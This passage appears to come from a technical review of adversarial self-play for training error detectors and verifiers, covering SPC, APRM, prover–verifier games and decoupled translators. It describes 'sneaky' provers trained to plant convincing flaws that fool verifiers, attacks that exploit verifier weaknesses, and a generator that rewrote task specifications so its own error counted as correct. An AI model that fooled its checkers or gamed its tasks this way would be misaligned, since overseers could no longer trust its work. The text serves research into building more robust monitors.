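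The program presumably applies a looser rule, since a generator could hardly have learned from this one. But if a difference in value is enough, the check can label true steps as wrong. Suppose the gold step is $x + y = 10$ and the generator writes $2x + 2y = 20$. The equations have the same solutions, and the edit is well within the limit. A program that represents each equation as its left side minus its right side would nevertheless find a difference:

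$$(2x + 2y - 20) - (x + y - 10) = x + y - 10$$

This is nonzero for some $x$ and $y$, so both the symbolic and the numerical comparison would report a difference. A program could avoid this particular mistake by comparing solutions. But a gold solution is one correct route among many, so a step can still differ from it without being false.

Errors of justification cause the opposite failure. In one of Juneja and colleagues' examples, a solver evaluates $(x^5-1)/(x-1)$ at $x=1$ and obtains 5 by cancelling $x-1$, which is division by zero at that point. A gold step that correctly took the limit as $x$ approaches 1 would contain the same algebra and answer, so the two comparisons would find no difference and miss the error. The legality check might catch it, if the program can determine that the solver was evaluating the expression rather than taking a limit.

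The misuse of Jensen's inequality described earlier is even harder to check, because the conclusion is true and no operation is illegal. Only the precondition check could label it wrong, and Juneja and colleagues specify what that check should return but not how to extract a theorem's conditions from ordinary prose. This suggests another reason, besides the generator's size, why APRM's detector misses such errors. If the label check can't recognise them, the generator loses a point for each one it writes.

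The similarity filter may also exclude some of the smallest edits. Changing one number in a long sentence often has little effect on its vector, so the similarity could exceed 0.9. How often this happens depends on the model that produces the vectors. Juneja and colleagues chose the thresholds by validation and report that results are robust to small changes in them, but they give no error rate in their description of the oracle.

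### Final answers, programs and proofs

A simpler label check would compare the solution's final answer with the known one. Prover–verifier games, which train on whole solutions, usually use this check, and it reliably shows whether the answer is correct. It is too coarse for a planted error, because a single attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to the altered step or succeed despite it. SPC's test in effect repeats the final-answer check and adds a control.

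Running a program gives a firmer label for a calculation, but it doesn't show whether the solver chose the right calculation. The mistaken solver added 25% of £80 to the reduced price instead of 25% of £60. A program would confirm that the first is £20, just as it would confirm that the second is £15.

A formal proof checker, such as the one for the language Lean, accepts a proof only if every inference follows from fixed rules. Someone still has to translate the problem into the formal language, and a faulty translation can make a valid proof irrelevant. Rejection is weaker evidence than acceptance, because a proof of a true claim can fail just by leaving out a detail. Showing that a planted claim is false would require a counterexample or a proof of its negation.

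### Answer keys that carry the generator's mistakes

Researchers often call self-play systems "grounded" when they rely on programs or proof checkers. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested how far such grounding protects a model from its own mistakes. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to misread "at most $n$" as "less than $n$". In each round, the model wrote programming tasks, each with a short specification and a program that implemented it. It then answered each task eight times from the specification alone and trained on the answers that matched an answer key.

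When the answer key came from running the model's own program, it contained the misreading on all 1,302 tasks that Chauhan and colleagues audited. For example, a program with this misreading returns 2 instead of 4 when it should count the numbers that are at most 7 in the list 4, 7, 9, 7, 2. After three rounds of training, the model answered no more than 3% of such test questions correctly. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the design nearly guarantees this result, since a program that contains a misreading produces answers that match it.

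They then took the key from a program the same model had written before it acquired the misreading. In four runs, correct answers rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds. This is the best case, because they knew in advance which model was free of that error. The same key writer also made another mistake they were studying, counting list positions from zero, on between 5% and 34% of the relevant tasks.

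Training on answers obtained by running the code did correct wrong predictions about what code does. The untrained model usually predicted that Python would round 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds it to 54. The training cut this kind of mistake from about 61% of test answers to 4%.

SPC and APRM avoid the direct form of this problem because their known answers and gold steps come from existing datasets, not from the generator. SPC's solvers are less independent. One of the three is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model its generator and detector both start from, and models with a common origin may share blind spots.

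Accurate labels also don't guarantee that a model learns the right rule. As Chauhan and colleagues' model recovered from its misreading, it began to overcount. For example, it might answer that three of the numbers in 4, 8, 2 are at most 7, wrongly including the 8. Such overcounts made up between 18% and 38% of its answers to questions where the limit was missing from the list. Only 4 of the generator's 10,924 tasks were of that kind, so the training data rarely distinguished the correct rule from "include the next number up". Chauhan and colleagues could not establish that this gap caused the overcounting, and some of the selected answers already contained the same faulty reasoning.

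They tried to fill the gap by asking the generator for lists without the limit, but it wrote none in 2,061 tasks they could check. In some of them it instead changed the specification, for example by adding that the limit itself "does not count", which made the misreading correct for that task.

SPC's rollout test leaves a similar gap. The solver failed every time it continued from a planted error and usually succeeded from the original steps. A detector could fit these examples by learning to recognise wrong steps or by learning to predict when a solver will fail. SPC's detector starts from human labels, which should favour the first rule, but the planted errors do little to reinforce it. Only errors the solver can recover from would distinguish the two rules, and the rollout test discards most of those.

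## Training the detector and how the two models change each other

Once the label check has marked a step right or wrong, the detector can train on it. SPC's detector, a critic, first imitates written critiques and then learns from the game, while APRM's learns only from the game. In both systems, the opponent that supplies the examples is also changing, so when one model improves, what the other has to learn changes.

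### SPC's critic before the game

Like SPC's generator, the critic starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, usually make better critics than ordinary chat models. But Chen and colleagues found that these models' critiques were slow and repetitive, and often ended without a clear verdict. They therefore had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, draft long critiques of right and wrong steps from PRM800K. GPT-4o then rewrote each draft as a summary of the solution so far, a short analysis of the last step and a verdict. They told GPT-4o to put the analysis before the verdict, to name the type of error if there was one, and not to count an unfinished solution as an error.

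A critique stayed in the training set only if its verdict matched the human label in PRM800K. This left about 21,800 critiques, 9,400 of correct steps and 12,400 of incorrect ones. The critic trained on them for three passes.

The SPC abstract claims that the method removes the need for human step labels, but this is true only once self-play has begun. Chen and colleagues used human labels to select every critique that the critic first imitated, and to get the pairs of right and wrong steps from which the generator learned to write errors. They did not try starting self-play without these labels.

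The measure of progress was how often the critic correctly judged single steps from ProcessBench, half of them right and half wrong. The critic at this stage, critic 0, scored 70.8%, below the 75.2% scored by its teacher, the model that drafted its critiques.

### Learning from right and wrong verdicts

In the game, the critic judges a mixture of planted errors and correct steps. A critique earns +1 if its verdict is correct and −1 if it isn't. Its analysis doesn't affect the reward, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason also earns +1.

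The training is *offline*, which means that the critic writes all its critiques before the update begins and no new ones during it. The first round used 6,400 critiques, half with correct verdicts and half with wrong ones. The update follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\; A\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

$x$ is the problem and the solution up to the step in question, and $y$ is the critique. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is the direction in which to change the model's weights $\theta$ to make that critique more likely. The advantage $A$ has the same form as the generator's, $R - b - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, and when it is negative, the update reverses direction and makes the critique less likely. Because half the critiques receive +1 and half receive −1, the average reward $b$ is zero, and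 $A$ is +1 or −1 before the KL penalty.

The fraction is the current model's probability of writing the critique divided by that of the model that wrote it. It equals 1 when the two models are the same, and it corrects for the model changing while the stored critiques do not. As a bad critique becomes less likely, the fraction shrinks, and so do the updates against it. Updates in favour of a good critique grow as it becomes more likely, and nothing in the formula caps this growth. The penalty for moving away from the initial model counteracts it, and Chen and colleagues also added ordinary imitation training, with a weight of 0.15, to keep the process stable.

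Pairing the critiques improved the results. The critic wrote four critiques for each planted error, and when these disagreed, a correct one and a wrong one formed a pair. The first round raised the critic's ProcessBench score from 70.8% to 76.8% with pairs, and to 75.0% without them. A likely reason is that correct verdicts in unpaired data come mostly from easy steps and wrong verdicts from hard ones, so the update also rewards whatever the critic tends to write about easy steps. Both critiques in a pair concern the same step, so they differ mainly in the analysis and the verdict.

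The benefit of pairing is less certain than the benefit of the round as a whole. With 3,400 test steps, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The six-point gain from the whole round is far larger than that error, but the 1.8-point difference between paired and unpaired training is not.

### A match that was too one-sided

The first round improved the critic more than the generator. Generator 0 got 20.6% of its valid errors past critic 0, but generator 1 got only 13.2% past critic 1. When Chen and colleagues then trained the critic on data from both matches, its score fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They suspect overfitting and compare the critic to a chess player who learns little from a much weaker opponent.

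They then matched generator 1 with the older critic 0, and the generator won 32.5% of the time. They retrained critic 0 on the data from both rounds to produce critic 2, which scored 77.7%. In an example they give, a solver wrongly claims that two expressions don't match. Critic 0 accepts the claim, while critic 2 points out that one expression can replace the other and calls the step a logical error.

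The pairing procedure suggests how a one-sided match could cause overfitting. If an error passes the critic with probability $w$, the chance that four critiques include both verdicts is

$$1 - w^4 - (1-w)^4$$

This share is 78% for $w = 0.325$ but only 43% for $w = 0.132$. The real shares are probably lower, because some errors nearly always pass and others almost never do. Still, a stronger critic produces fewer usable pairs. Wrong verdicts must also make up half the training data, so when they are rare, the critic trains on the same small set of errors repeatedly.

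But the two second rounds also differed in which model wrote the critiques. In the successful round, critic 0 wrote all of them and was then trained on them. The failed round mixed critiques by critic 0 and critic 1. Chen and colleagues don't specify which critic that training started from, but either way some of the critiques came from a different model. The difference in balance or the difference in who wrote the critiques could explain part of the drop. The gain from critic 1 to critic 2 is also only 0.9 points, about the size of the sampling error.

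The successful schedule also lacks much of what "self-play" suggests, because no generator trained against an updated critic. Generator 1 learned from games against critic 0, and generator 2 learned from those games and from generator 1's games against critic 0. Critic 1 contributed nothing to the final models. SPC's results therefore support training a detector on errors selected because they fool a detector, but they don't show two models making each other better.

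There is also no evidence about longer training, because Chen and colleagues ran only two rounds. Generator 2 got 30.3% of its valid errors past critic 0, a slightly smaller share than generator 1, although more of its attempts harmed the solver. Chen and colleagues don't report how generator 2 performed against critic 2.

### How a detector can forget

A small game shows what can go wrong when the two models do keep responding to each other. Suppose that there are only two types of error, miscalculations and misreadings of the problem, and that the detector can guard against one type at a time. An error passes with these probabilities:

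| | Detector guards against miscalculations | Detector guards against misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Generator writes miscalculations | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Generator writes misreadings | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose the models take turns, each finding its best response to the other. If the detector is guarding against miscalculations, the generator switches to misreadings, and 60% of its errors pass. The detector then guards against misreadings instead, and the share that passes falls to 10%. The generator goes back to miscalculations, the detector follows, and the cycle repeats, leaving neither model better than it was at the start.

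This doesn't show up in the win rate. A developer who measured it after each detector update would find 10% every time and could conclude that the detector was excellent, even though it would miss 60% of the errors it had just stopped guarding against.

The game has an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. Let $g$ be the probability that the detector guards against miscalculations. A miscalculation then passes with probability $0.6 - 0.5g$, and a misreading with probability $0.1 + 0.5g$. These are equal at $g = 1/2$, so the generator then has no reason to prefer either type. By the same reasoning, the generator makes each type of error half the time, and 35% of its errors pass.

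On an even mixture of errors, a detector that guards against one type passes 35%, the same as the equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium strategy does better in the worst case, where it still passes 35% but the specialised detector passes 60%. Developers seldom know which errors a solver will make. If 80% were misreadings and the rest miscalculations, a detector last trained on miscalculations would pass $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 50\%$ of them.

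APRM keeps old errors in its training data, which is meant to prevent such forgetting. Half of its detector's training examples are gold steps, and the other half are errors from the current generator and earlier versions of it. In the small game, the stored errors would soon include both types, so the detector would lose reward as soon as it stopped guarding against either. A real detector might do better than 35%, because it could learn to catch both types at once, which the game rules out. SPC merges data from two rounds, which has a similar effect on a smaller scale. How much the old errors help is unknown, since Juneja and colleagues never trained APRM without them.

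### APRM's alternating updates

APRM's detector, a process reward model, also starts from Llama-3.1-8B. Its reward is +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. Since half its examples are gold steps, labelling every step "right" would give an average reward of about zero. Its objective includes the same penalty and entropy bonus as the generator's.

Training updates one model for five gradient steps while the other stays fixed, and then the two swap, so neither can improve much before the other responds. By contrast, SPC collected thousands of critiques between updates, which meant one side could get far ahead. Juneja and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps, or about 1,000 swaps if each step is one update. The run took 72 hours of processor time, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS, which trains a detector on data collected by searching through possible solutions.

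Short turns don't prevent cycling, so APRM also changes the update rule. If $z_t$ contains the weights of both models at step $t$, $F$ is the gradient of their losses and $\eta$ is the step size, the *optimistic* rule is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\bigl(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\bigr)$$

The bracket equals $F(z_t)$ plus the latest change, $F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})$. Adding this change roughly predicts the opponent's next move, on the assumption that the gradient will keep changing as it just has.

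A simple game shows the benefit. One player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both take ordinary gradient steps at the same time with step size $\eta = 0.1$, they circle the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step. Under the optimistic rule they also circle it, but the distance soon shrinks by about 0.5% per step.

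APRM differs from this example more than the formula suggests, because its two models take turns updating. While one model makes its five updates, the other stays fixed, so changes in the gradient come from the first model's own updates and from sampling noise. That noise could be considerable with batches of only four examples.

Even so, the optimistic rule seems to make a large difference. When Juneja and colleagues removed it, the accuracy of the 20-billion-parameter solver fell from 85.2% to 79.2%. Removing the entropy bonus instead lowered accuracy less, to 80.9%, and removing both lowered it to 78.4%. If the two measures worked independently, removing both should have lowered accuracy by about ten points. It fell by about seven, so they probably address some of the same problems.

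The results on each set of problems can also be compared with those for ReST-MCTS:

| Detector guiding the solver | MATH (%) | JEEBench (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRM, full method | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 |
| APRM without the entropy bonus | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 |
| APRM without the optimistic update | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 |
| APRM without either | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 |
| ReST-MCTS | 91.0 | 68.3 | 84.7 |

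Without the optimistic update, APRM falls below ReST-MCTS on all three sets, though only narrowly on two. In this experiment, self-play therefore beat fixed data only when the training also kept the game stable.

### Does the game reach an equilibrium?

Juneja and colleagues support this design with two theorems. The first is that the game has at least one equilibrium, which follows from a standard result because each model has a finite number of possible outputs and the average rewards change smoothly with the probabilities of those outputs. The second is that the optimistic rule converges to a unique equilibrium, and the distance to it shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

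The convergence theorem depends on a property called strong monotonicity. For some $\mu > 0$ and any two points $a$ and $b$, the gradient must satisfy

$$\langle F(a) - F(b),\; a - b\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\,\lVert a - b\rVert^2$$

Roughly, this means that the two players' combined movement always has a pull back towards the equilibrium. Juneja and colleagues argue that the penalty and the entropy bonus guarantee it. These terms make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own strategy, so that the payoff curves downwards and has a single peak for any fixed opponent. But concavity in each player's own strategy doesn't make a game monotone. Consider the payoffs

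$$u_1 = -\tfrac12 x^2 + 2xy \qquad\qquad u_2 = -\tfrac12 y^2 + 2xy$$

Each is strongly concave in its own player's variable. The best reply to $y$ is $x = 2y$, and the best reply to $x$ is $y = 2x$, so the only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. But if both players start at 1, their best replies take them to 2, then to 4, and so on. The gradient is $F = (x - 2y,\; y - 2x)$, which equals $(-1,-1)$ at $(1,1)$ and zero at the equilibrium. The inner product of the change in $F$ and the change in position between these two points is −2, but monotonicity requires a positive number. With a step size of 0.1, the optimistic rule moves the players about 11% farther from the equilibrium per step, slightly faster than ordinary gradient steps do.

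The argument does work for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the last term of $u_2$ is $-2xy$, the two interaction terms cancel in the inner product and only the concave parts remain. APRM's game is not zero-sum. When the detector catches an error, the generator receives 0 and the detector receives +1. When the detector flags a harmless step, both receive −1.

Strong enough penalties could still make such a game monotone. In the example above, the squared terms would need to be at least twice as large. But APRM's penalty and bonus have weights of only 0.01 each, while the rewards range from −1 to +1. Juneja and colleagues don't show that these weights are large enough.

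The theorem also does not apply directly to the training. The payoffs are concave in the probabilities of outputs, but training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and the payoffs are generally not concave in those. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say they do not claim to find the equilibrium. The theory is best read as a reason to try the optimistic rule, while the evidence that the rule helps comes from the ablation.

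Even if training reached an equilibrium, that would only mean the detector could not do better against this generator, with its particular range of errors. In the small game above, more than a third of errors still pass at equilibrium, and the result does not show how well the detector would catch a third type of error that the generator never writes.

### Evidence on pacing from other games

Software makes it easier to test whether the opponent has to keep changing, because running a program's tests can show that a planted bug is real. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a single 32-billion-parameter model both to break working programs and to repair them. Some of its failed repairs become new bugs to fix, so the training includes natural errors as well as planted ones. Self-play raised the model's scores on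 two collections of real programming problems by 10.4 and 7.8 points.

To find out what self-play added, Wei and colleagues trained one version of the model only to repair bugs, using a fixed set of bugs from earlier self-play runs. It did worse than the version that played both roles. A version that only planted bugs got worse at solving the problems. The repair-only version's bugs came from the same kind of opponent, so its weaker result looks like evidence that the bugs need to keep changing. But the full version also practised planting bugs, which requires finding out how a program works and which tests cover it, so some of its advantage may have come from that practice.

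Their reward for planting bugs was designed to keep the two roles balanced. If $s$ is the share of repair attempts that succeed, a valid bug earns

$$r = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1\\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A bug that the model fixes in one attempt out of ten gets a reward of 0.82, and one that it never fixes gets −0.8. SPC and APRM have no such limit on difficulty, and give the highest reward for an error that the detector always misses.

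However, this balancing had almost no effect, as a simpler reward of +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one worked nearly as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the model which bugs are suitably hard. The instructions for planting bugs had a clearer effect. When the prompt simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, which were less useful for training than bugs made by removing large pieces of code.

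This finding raises the question of whether SPC and APRM need to reward the generator for fooling the detector. A generator that merely wrote valid and varied errors might train the detector just as well. Neither system's ablations test this.

A second game gives clearer evidence against leaving one side fixed. In *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), five players each use a source document to write a text, such as a summary or a mathematics problem with its solution. One player, the "spy", sees a copy of the document with part missing. All five then read the results and vote on who the spy was. Voters earn a reward for identifying the spy, and writers do better when they attract fewer votes. The spy's identity is known from the setup, so no label check is needed.

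Training alternates between writing and voting, with one side fixed while the other learns. Once the voters find the spy easily, more practice at voting adds little, so it is better to improve the writers until voting becomes hard again. Chen and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their one-sided match.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained in this way improved from 68.2% to 79.5% on a set of 500 problems from MATH. When the voters stayed fixed, the model reached 71.8% after 40 rounds of training and only 72.3% after 100, apparently because fixed voters stop being useful once the writers become better than the voters can judge. When the writers stayed fixed, the model ended at 69.2%. These scores measure how well the model solves problems, so they are weak evidence of how good a detector the training produces.

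### The cost of passing an error and of rejecting a sound step

The rewards in SPC and APRM treat passing a wrong step and rejecting a right one as equally bad. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a *soundness* mistake and the second a *completeness* mistake, and argues that they often aren't equally bad. If a solver is working under the detector's supervision, a soundness mistake lets the solver build on an error, while a completeness mistake usually just means it has to try again.

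Balcan and colleagues analyse a detector that judges examples one at a time and learns the correct answer from an expert after each one. The examples can come in any order and from any source, so the results also cover an opponent that picks each one to cause a mistake. They assume that one of $n$ candidate rules judges steps correctly, and count the mistakes the detector might make in the worst case.

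If both kinds of mistake are acceptable, the detector can follow the majority of the rules that are still possible. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes, or 10 for 1,024 rules. A detector that must never pass a wrong step has to reject any step that even one remaining rule rejects. Each mistaken rejection may eliminate only one rule, so it can make up to $n - 1$ mistakes, or 1,023.

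Allowing a few soundness mistakes removes most of this cost. With at most $k$ of them, the total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest $m$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{m}{i} \le n$$

For 1,024 rules, this limit falls from 1,023 to 44 if the detector may accept one wrong step, and to 18 if it may accept two. The reduction is even larger for some sets of rules. In the set that Balcan and colleagues use to show the $n-1$ result, allowing one soundness mistake reduces the total from $n-1$ to one.

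A detector in an adversarial game that tried never to pass an error would therefore end up rejecting a great many sound steps. A more practical approach is to give the two mistakes different costs, which Balcan and colleagues also analyse. Suppose that passing a wrong step costs $c_s$, rejecting a right one costs $c_c$, and the detector estimates that a step is wrong with probability $p$. Flagging the step has the lower expected cost when

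$$p > \frac{c_c}{c_s + c_c}$$

If flagging a correct step is as bad as missing an error, the detector should flag a step when it is more likely wrong than right. If missing an error is four times as bad, the detector should flag a step whenever the probability $p$ that it is wrong exceeds 0.2.

Equal rewards didn't keep SPC's critic balanced. In the first round, its error recall on PRM800K rose from 74.2% to 86.1%, but its correct-step recall fell from 67.8% to 59.4%, so part of the gain in error recall came from flagging more steps of every kind, including correct ones. Critic 2 was more balanced, with an error recall of 76.9% and a correct-step recall of 74.8%. Both systems train their detectors on roughly equal numbers of right and wrong steps. Where wrong steps are rarer, a detector trained this way will tend to overestimate $p$ and flag too many steps.

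Balcan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for a detector to learn from the consequences of its own verdicts. With the same amount of data, a detector that instead learns by watching an expert supervise the same solver can have a higher rate of soundness mistakes, by a factor that grows with the complexity of the set of possible rules. In the example behind the proof, this detector wrongly rejects a sound step early on, and the solver responds with a kind of reasoning that contains a hidden error. The expert would not have rejected that step, so the detector's training data contains almost no examples of the reasoning that follows.

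The solver in this analysis responds to feedback but doesn't train to fool the detector, and the expert's labels are always correct. Neither condition holds in SPC or APRM. Their detectors also judge altered steps one at a time, so they never see how a solver continues after a rejection.

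## Games over whole solutions: provers and verifiers

In SPC and APRM, the opponent changes one step in an existing solution. In a *prover–verifier game*, the opponent, called the *prover*, writes the whole solution, and the detector, called the *verifier*, gives it a single score. Because a whole solution ends in an answer, an answer key can supply the label without rollouts or a comparison with gold steps.

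According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), developers have mainly used these games to improve the prover, by making its output easier for a weaker verifier to check. But the verifier trains on deceptive solutions, so the games also show whether such training makes a detector harder to fool.

### A prover that always argues for "yes"

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes/no questions. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly. The prover sends it one message and earns a reward if the verifier answers "yes", whatever the true answer, so it helps the verifier when the true answer is yes and deceives it when the true answer is no. A good verifier is *complete*, meaning that some prover can always get a "yes" from it when the true answer is yes, and *sound*, meaning that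 no prover can do so when the true answer is no.

Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any pattern in its messages, so the prover's best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, and a complete and sound way of checking answers exists, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the two models have found one. If both commit at once, that outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is one where the verifier ignores the prover.

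Anil and colleagues tried the game on small images that each contained one plus sign, in red or blue. The verifier had to name the colour but could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every "yes" case and rejected at least 99% of the "no" cases. A verifier trained with a prover that only ever helped rejected none of them. (The results tables call this measure precision, but a verifier that accepts every true "yes" can't have a precision of zero, so the figure must be the share of "no" cases rejected.)

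They used this test because a verifier can reach high accuracy during training without checking anything, if the prover's messages happen to contain a sign of the right answer that the verifier can learn.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapted the game to written solutions of grade-school word problems. The prover is a large model from the GPT-4 family, prompted either to be "helpful" by solving the problem and explaining each step, or to be "sneaky" by adding a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The verifier comes from the same family but, in the main experiments, had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one.

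The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem $x$, a right one $z^+$ and a wrong one $z^-$. Apart from a term that keeps the scores near zero, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(V(x,z^+) - V(x,z^-)\bigr)$$

$V$ is the verifier's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right solution scores further above the wrong one.

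The prover's reward depends on $V'$, the solution's score minus the average for a batch of solutions written to the same problem in the same role:

| Role and answer | Above-average score | Average score or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, right answer | $V'$ | −1 |
| Helpful, wrong answer | $-V'$ | −1 |
| Sneaky, wrong answer | $V'$ | −1 |
| Sneaky, right answer | $-V'$ | −1 |

A sneaky prover that writes a right solution with $V' = 0.5$ therefore gets −0.5, while an unconvincing wrong solution gets −1. SPC gives −1 in both cases. Kirchner and colleagues chose this scheme to prioritise being convincing over being wrong. They also tried the opposite priority, with a flat penalty for any right solution from the sneaky prover. That reward resembles APRM's, which favours making the generator reliably wrong before making it hard to catch. Under the flat penalty, the sneaky prover quickly learned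 to write wrong solutions but only slowly learned to make them convincing, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

Each round trains the verifier and then the prover, both from their original weights, so only the solutions carry over between rounds. The verifier trains on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each. Old tricks therefore stay in the training data, but their share shrinks as rounds accumulate because the number of solutions per problem is fixed. The prover's training in each round ends when the verifier scores its sneaky wrong solutions as highly as its helpful right ones.

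The errors became less obvious over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then writes that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, gets 15 for Shawna, and then correctly multiplies 15 by 5 to get 75 for her father. Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate small portions of each sneaky solution. The average rating rose over the rounds while the worst portion's rating stayed very low, so the flaws had become more isolated, though GPT-4 could still find them.

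### What happened to the verifiers

All these results come from 2024 models and from problems that Kirchner and colleagues themselves call relatively easy.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers to attack each one after it had stopped learning. Two of the three attacks counted as successful when at least 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and these scored as highly as right ones. The number of training steps an attack needed rose over five rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training computation. Against a verifier with a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. Tests with new attackers give stronger evidence of robustness than a detector's results against the opponent it trained with, since each new attacker could look for new weaknesses. But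 all the attackers came from the same base model, and Kirchner and colleagues call their set of attacks far from complete.

The third attack assigned the prover no role and rewarded it only for a high score. With enough training, the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. By the earlier argument about SPC, it should have stopped making errors, because correct solutions usually pass more easily. But the highest scores can belong to wrong solutions that exploit a flaw in the verifier, and a prover trained for long enough finds them.

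Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifier's accuracy by having it pick the best of several solutions from the helpful prover, half of which were correct. The share of correct picks rose over the rounds. The errors were natural, because the helpful prover was trained to give correct solutions. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, and these may also have become easier to check, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the verifier.

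The verifier's size mattered too. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced gibberish. When it had as much computation as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover very similar to its verifier can anticipate the verifier's mistakes, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. SPC and APRM both pair models of equal size, and SPC's critic still improved, so equal size does not always prevent improvement.

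### Human readers and the loss of accuracy

When a prover was trained only to get right answers, its solutions became hard to read and eventually largely unintelligible, and it solved each problem several times over. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that readers made nearly twice as many errors judging this prover's solutions as they did judging less optimised ones. Kirchner and colleagues had 75 contractors judge solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds for each. After removing four contractors who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements on a balanced set of right and wrong solutions. They also left out problems that a prover always or never solved in 128 attempts, about a third of the total.

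Readers judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately with each round. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the initial model, which solved far fewer problems. The game therefore preserved readability, which training on answers alone had greatly reduced, but did not improve it.

The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten readers had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy fell in later rounds. Practice would have raised it, so either the errors were harder or the readers were tired, and the pilot's design makes it impossible to tell which.

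Training the prover to write readable solutions limited its gains in accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover's accuracy improved only half as much as that of a prover trained on answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained on answers alone. One likely reason is that the same text has to be both the prover's working and an explanation for the verifier. The helpful and sneaky provers also share weights, and the helpful one's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

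### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested solving the problem first and rewriting the solution afterwards. Kim and Lee built this *decoupled* game. They trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, only to answer correctly, then froze it. A translator built on the same model rewrites the solver's work. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Without the true answer, it would have to solve the problem itself to be sure its answer was wrong.

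Their theorem describes a game where the verifier commits first and the translator gives its best response in both roles. The players are in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts every faithful translation whose answer is right.
- The verifier rejects every solution whose answer is wrong, whoever wrote it.

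The proof assumes that the translator can produce any text, that a perfect verifier is available, and that a solution counts as correct whenever its final answer is right. These assumptions leave a large gap, because a verifier that works out each answer itself and ignores the reasoning satisfies the theorem. The translator can then write nonsense as long as it ends with the solver's answer. In practice, solutions might become readable because the verifier is too weak to work out the answers itself, but the theorem does not include that weakness. Kirchner and colleagues' version of the theorem has the same gap.

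The training also departs from the theorem when the solver is wrong. In theory, the faithful translator should make the wrong answer as convincing as it can. Kim and Lee instead gave it $-v'$ for an above-average score $v'$, presumably to discourage it from hiding the solver's mistakes, but gave it −2 for a score at or below the average. They compared four translations at a time and scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so $v'$ could not exceed $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. A convincing translation of a wrong solution therefore still earned more than an unconvincing one.

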